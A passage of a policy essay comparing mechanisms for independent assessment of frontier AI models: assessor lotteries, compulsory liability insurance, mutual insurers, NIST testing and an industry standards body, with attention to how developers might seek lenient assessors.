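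Suppose that five assessors would wrongly pass an unsafe system with probabilities of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%. If the developer chooses the most lenient, the system has a 30% chance of passing. Choosing the assessor by lottery cuts that to 20%. If the developer may first strike one assessor without giving a reason, and strikes the strictest, the chance rises to 22.5%. The strike loses only a quarter of the lottery's benefit, which may be acceptable if it lets a developer exclude an assessor it really distrusts. Requiring the developer to state a reason would make the strike harder to abuse.

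The clearinghouse would also need to restrict other dealings between auditors and developers. An assigned AI auditor could still be lenient in the hope of later business from the developer, such as consulting work, just as a rating agency could under Senator Franken's plan.

Finally, politicians might interfere with the clearinghouse. According to the memo, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less expert, and partisan influence on them is growing. A federal body that assigned auditors by judgement would be exposed to the same influence, whereas a public lottery would be harder to manipulate.

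### Compulsory insurance

The AI Frontiers essay rejects the IVO model because developers would choose and pay their own certifiers. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. Insurers would have a direct financial reason to assess risk accurately because they would have to pay for the harm if they misjudged a model, whereas an IVO that wrongly passes one may lose its reputation.

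Insurers may also reduce risk as well as measure it. The Institute for Law & AI compares AI insurers with fire insurers. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but the owner has no financial reason to consider that benefit. An insurer that covers most of the street does have a reason, so it may pay for precautions that no single owner would. An insurer that covered several AI developers might fund safety research for the same reason.

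However, insurers also compete for clients. If the developer can choose its insurer, one that demands expensive safeguards may lose the business to one that requires fewer. The lenient insurer will eventually lose money on claims if accidents are common, but if they are rare, it could collect premiums for many years before having to pay for one. Similarly, a rating agency can profit from inflated ratings until the debt it rated defaults.

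The insurer's liability is also limited, and the worst AI accidents might cost far more than any insurer could pay. If a weakness adds 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a $100 billion disaster, the expected cost to society is $100 million a year. If the policy pays out at most $2 billion, the insurer's expected cost is only $2 million a year, so it has little reason to demand a fix that costs $10 million. Insurance therefore gives good incentives to prevent moderate accidents but poor incentives to prevent the catastrophes that frontier assessments mainly address.

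Insurers may not want to do the assessing. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers can't see which models their clients use, how the clients govern them or whether the safeguards they describe exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify such things. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* gives one reason. An insurer may prefer not to look for weaknesses in a client's network because it can face legal claims itself if it finds one and doesn't act on it.

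Some insurers would rather leave the market. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press. Hadfield and Freedman say that insurers can't price AI risk until governments clarify who is liable for what.

Supporters have proposed several ways around these problems. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and recommends the same for severe AI risks. This would produce estimates, but nobody could check them against a record of real losses.

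Trout (2024) proposes that developers pay a compulsory fee for each large training run in return for government cover. The fee would be based mainly on how much computing power the run used. A developer couldn't lower such a fee by finding a friendly assessor. But if the fee depended only on computing power, a careful developer would pay as much as a reckless one.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests a mutual insurer for frontier developers that would enforce standards and review incidents. Each member would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to want its rivals assessed strictly. The members might still agree on low standards to save money, and they would have to trust one another's experts with commercial secrets.

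Insurance could still improve selection if the insurer hired the assessor. Like a clothing brand that sends auditors to a supplier's factory, the insurer would suffer if the assessor missed something. That makes it a better judge of assessors than the developer, at least for losses below the policy limit.

### Testing by the government or by one industry body

If a government agency tests the models, the developer does not choose the assessor. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to evaluate AI models on "blind" data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Blind data makes it harder for developers to prepare a model for the test, but test scores provide little information about how a company guards its models or makes decisions.

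Government testing can also be secretive. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticised a White House evaluation framework under which the government would not disclose which companies were covered, what criteria it used or who its "trusted partners" were. Outsiders can't tell whether such an evaluator is lenient or whether politics affected the result. Publishing the criteria and the evaluators' names would remove much of this uncertainty without exposing dangerous details.

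King writes that the country can benefit from the expertise of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation without putting it in charge of regulation, for which it has no legal authority. He wants Congress to invest in the centre's technical capacity so that it can supply methods for others to use. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre. The centre could also do the random re-checks that the current bill lacks. Repeating a sample of an IVO's tests would take fewer staff than assessing every developer, and the centre would not depend on developers for future work.

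The industry's own alternative is a single standards body. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. With only one body, a developer could not choose a more lenient one. But if the developers also funded and governed it, they could jointly press for easier tests, and there would be no competing assessor to reveal that standards had fallen.
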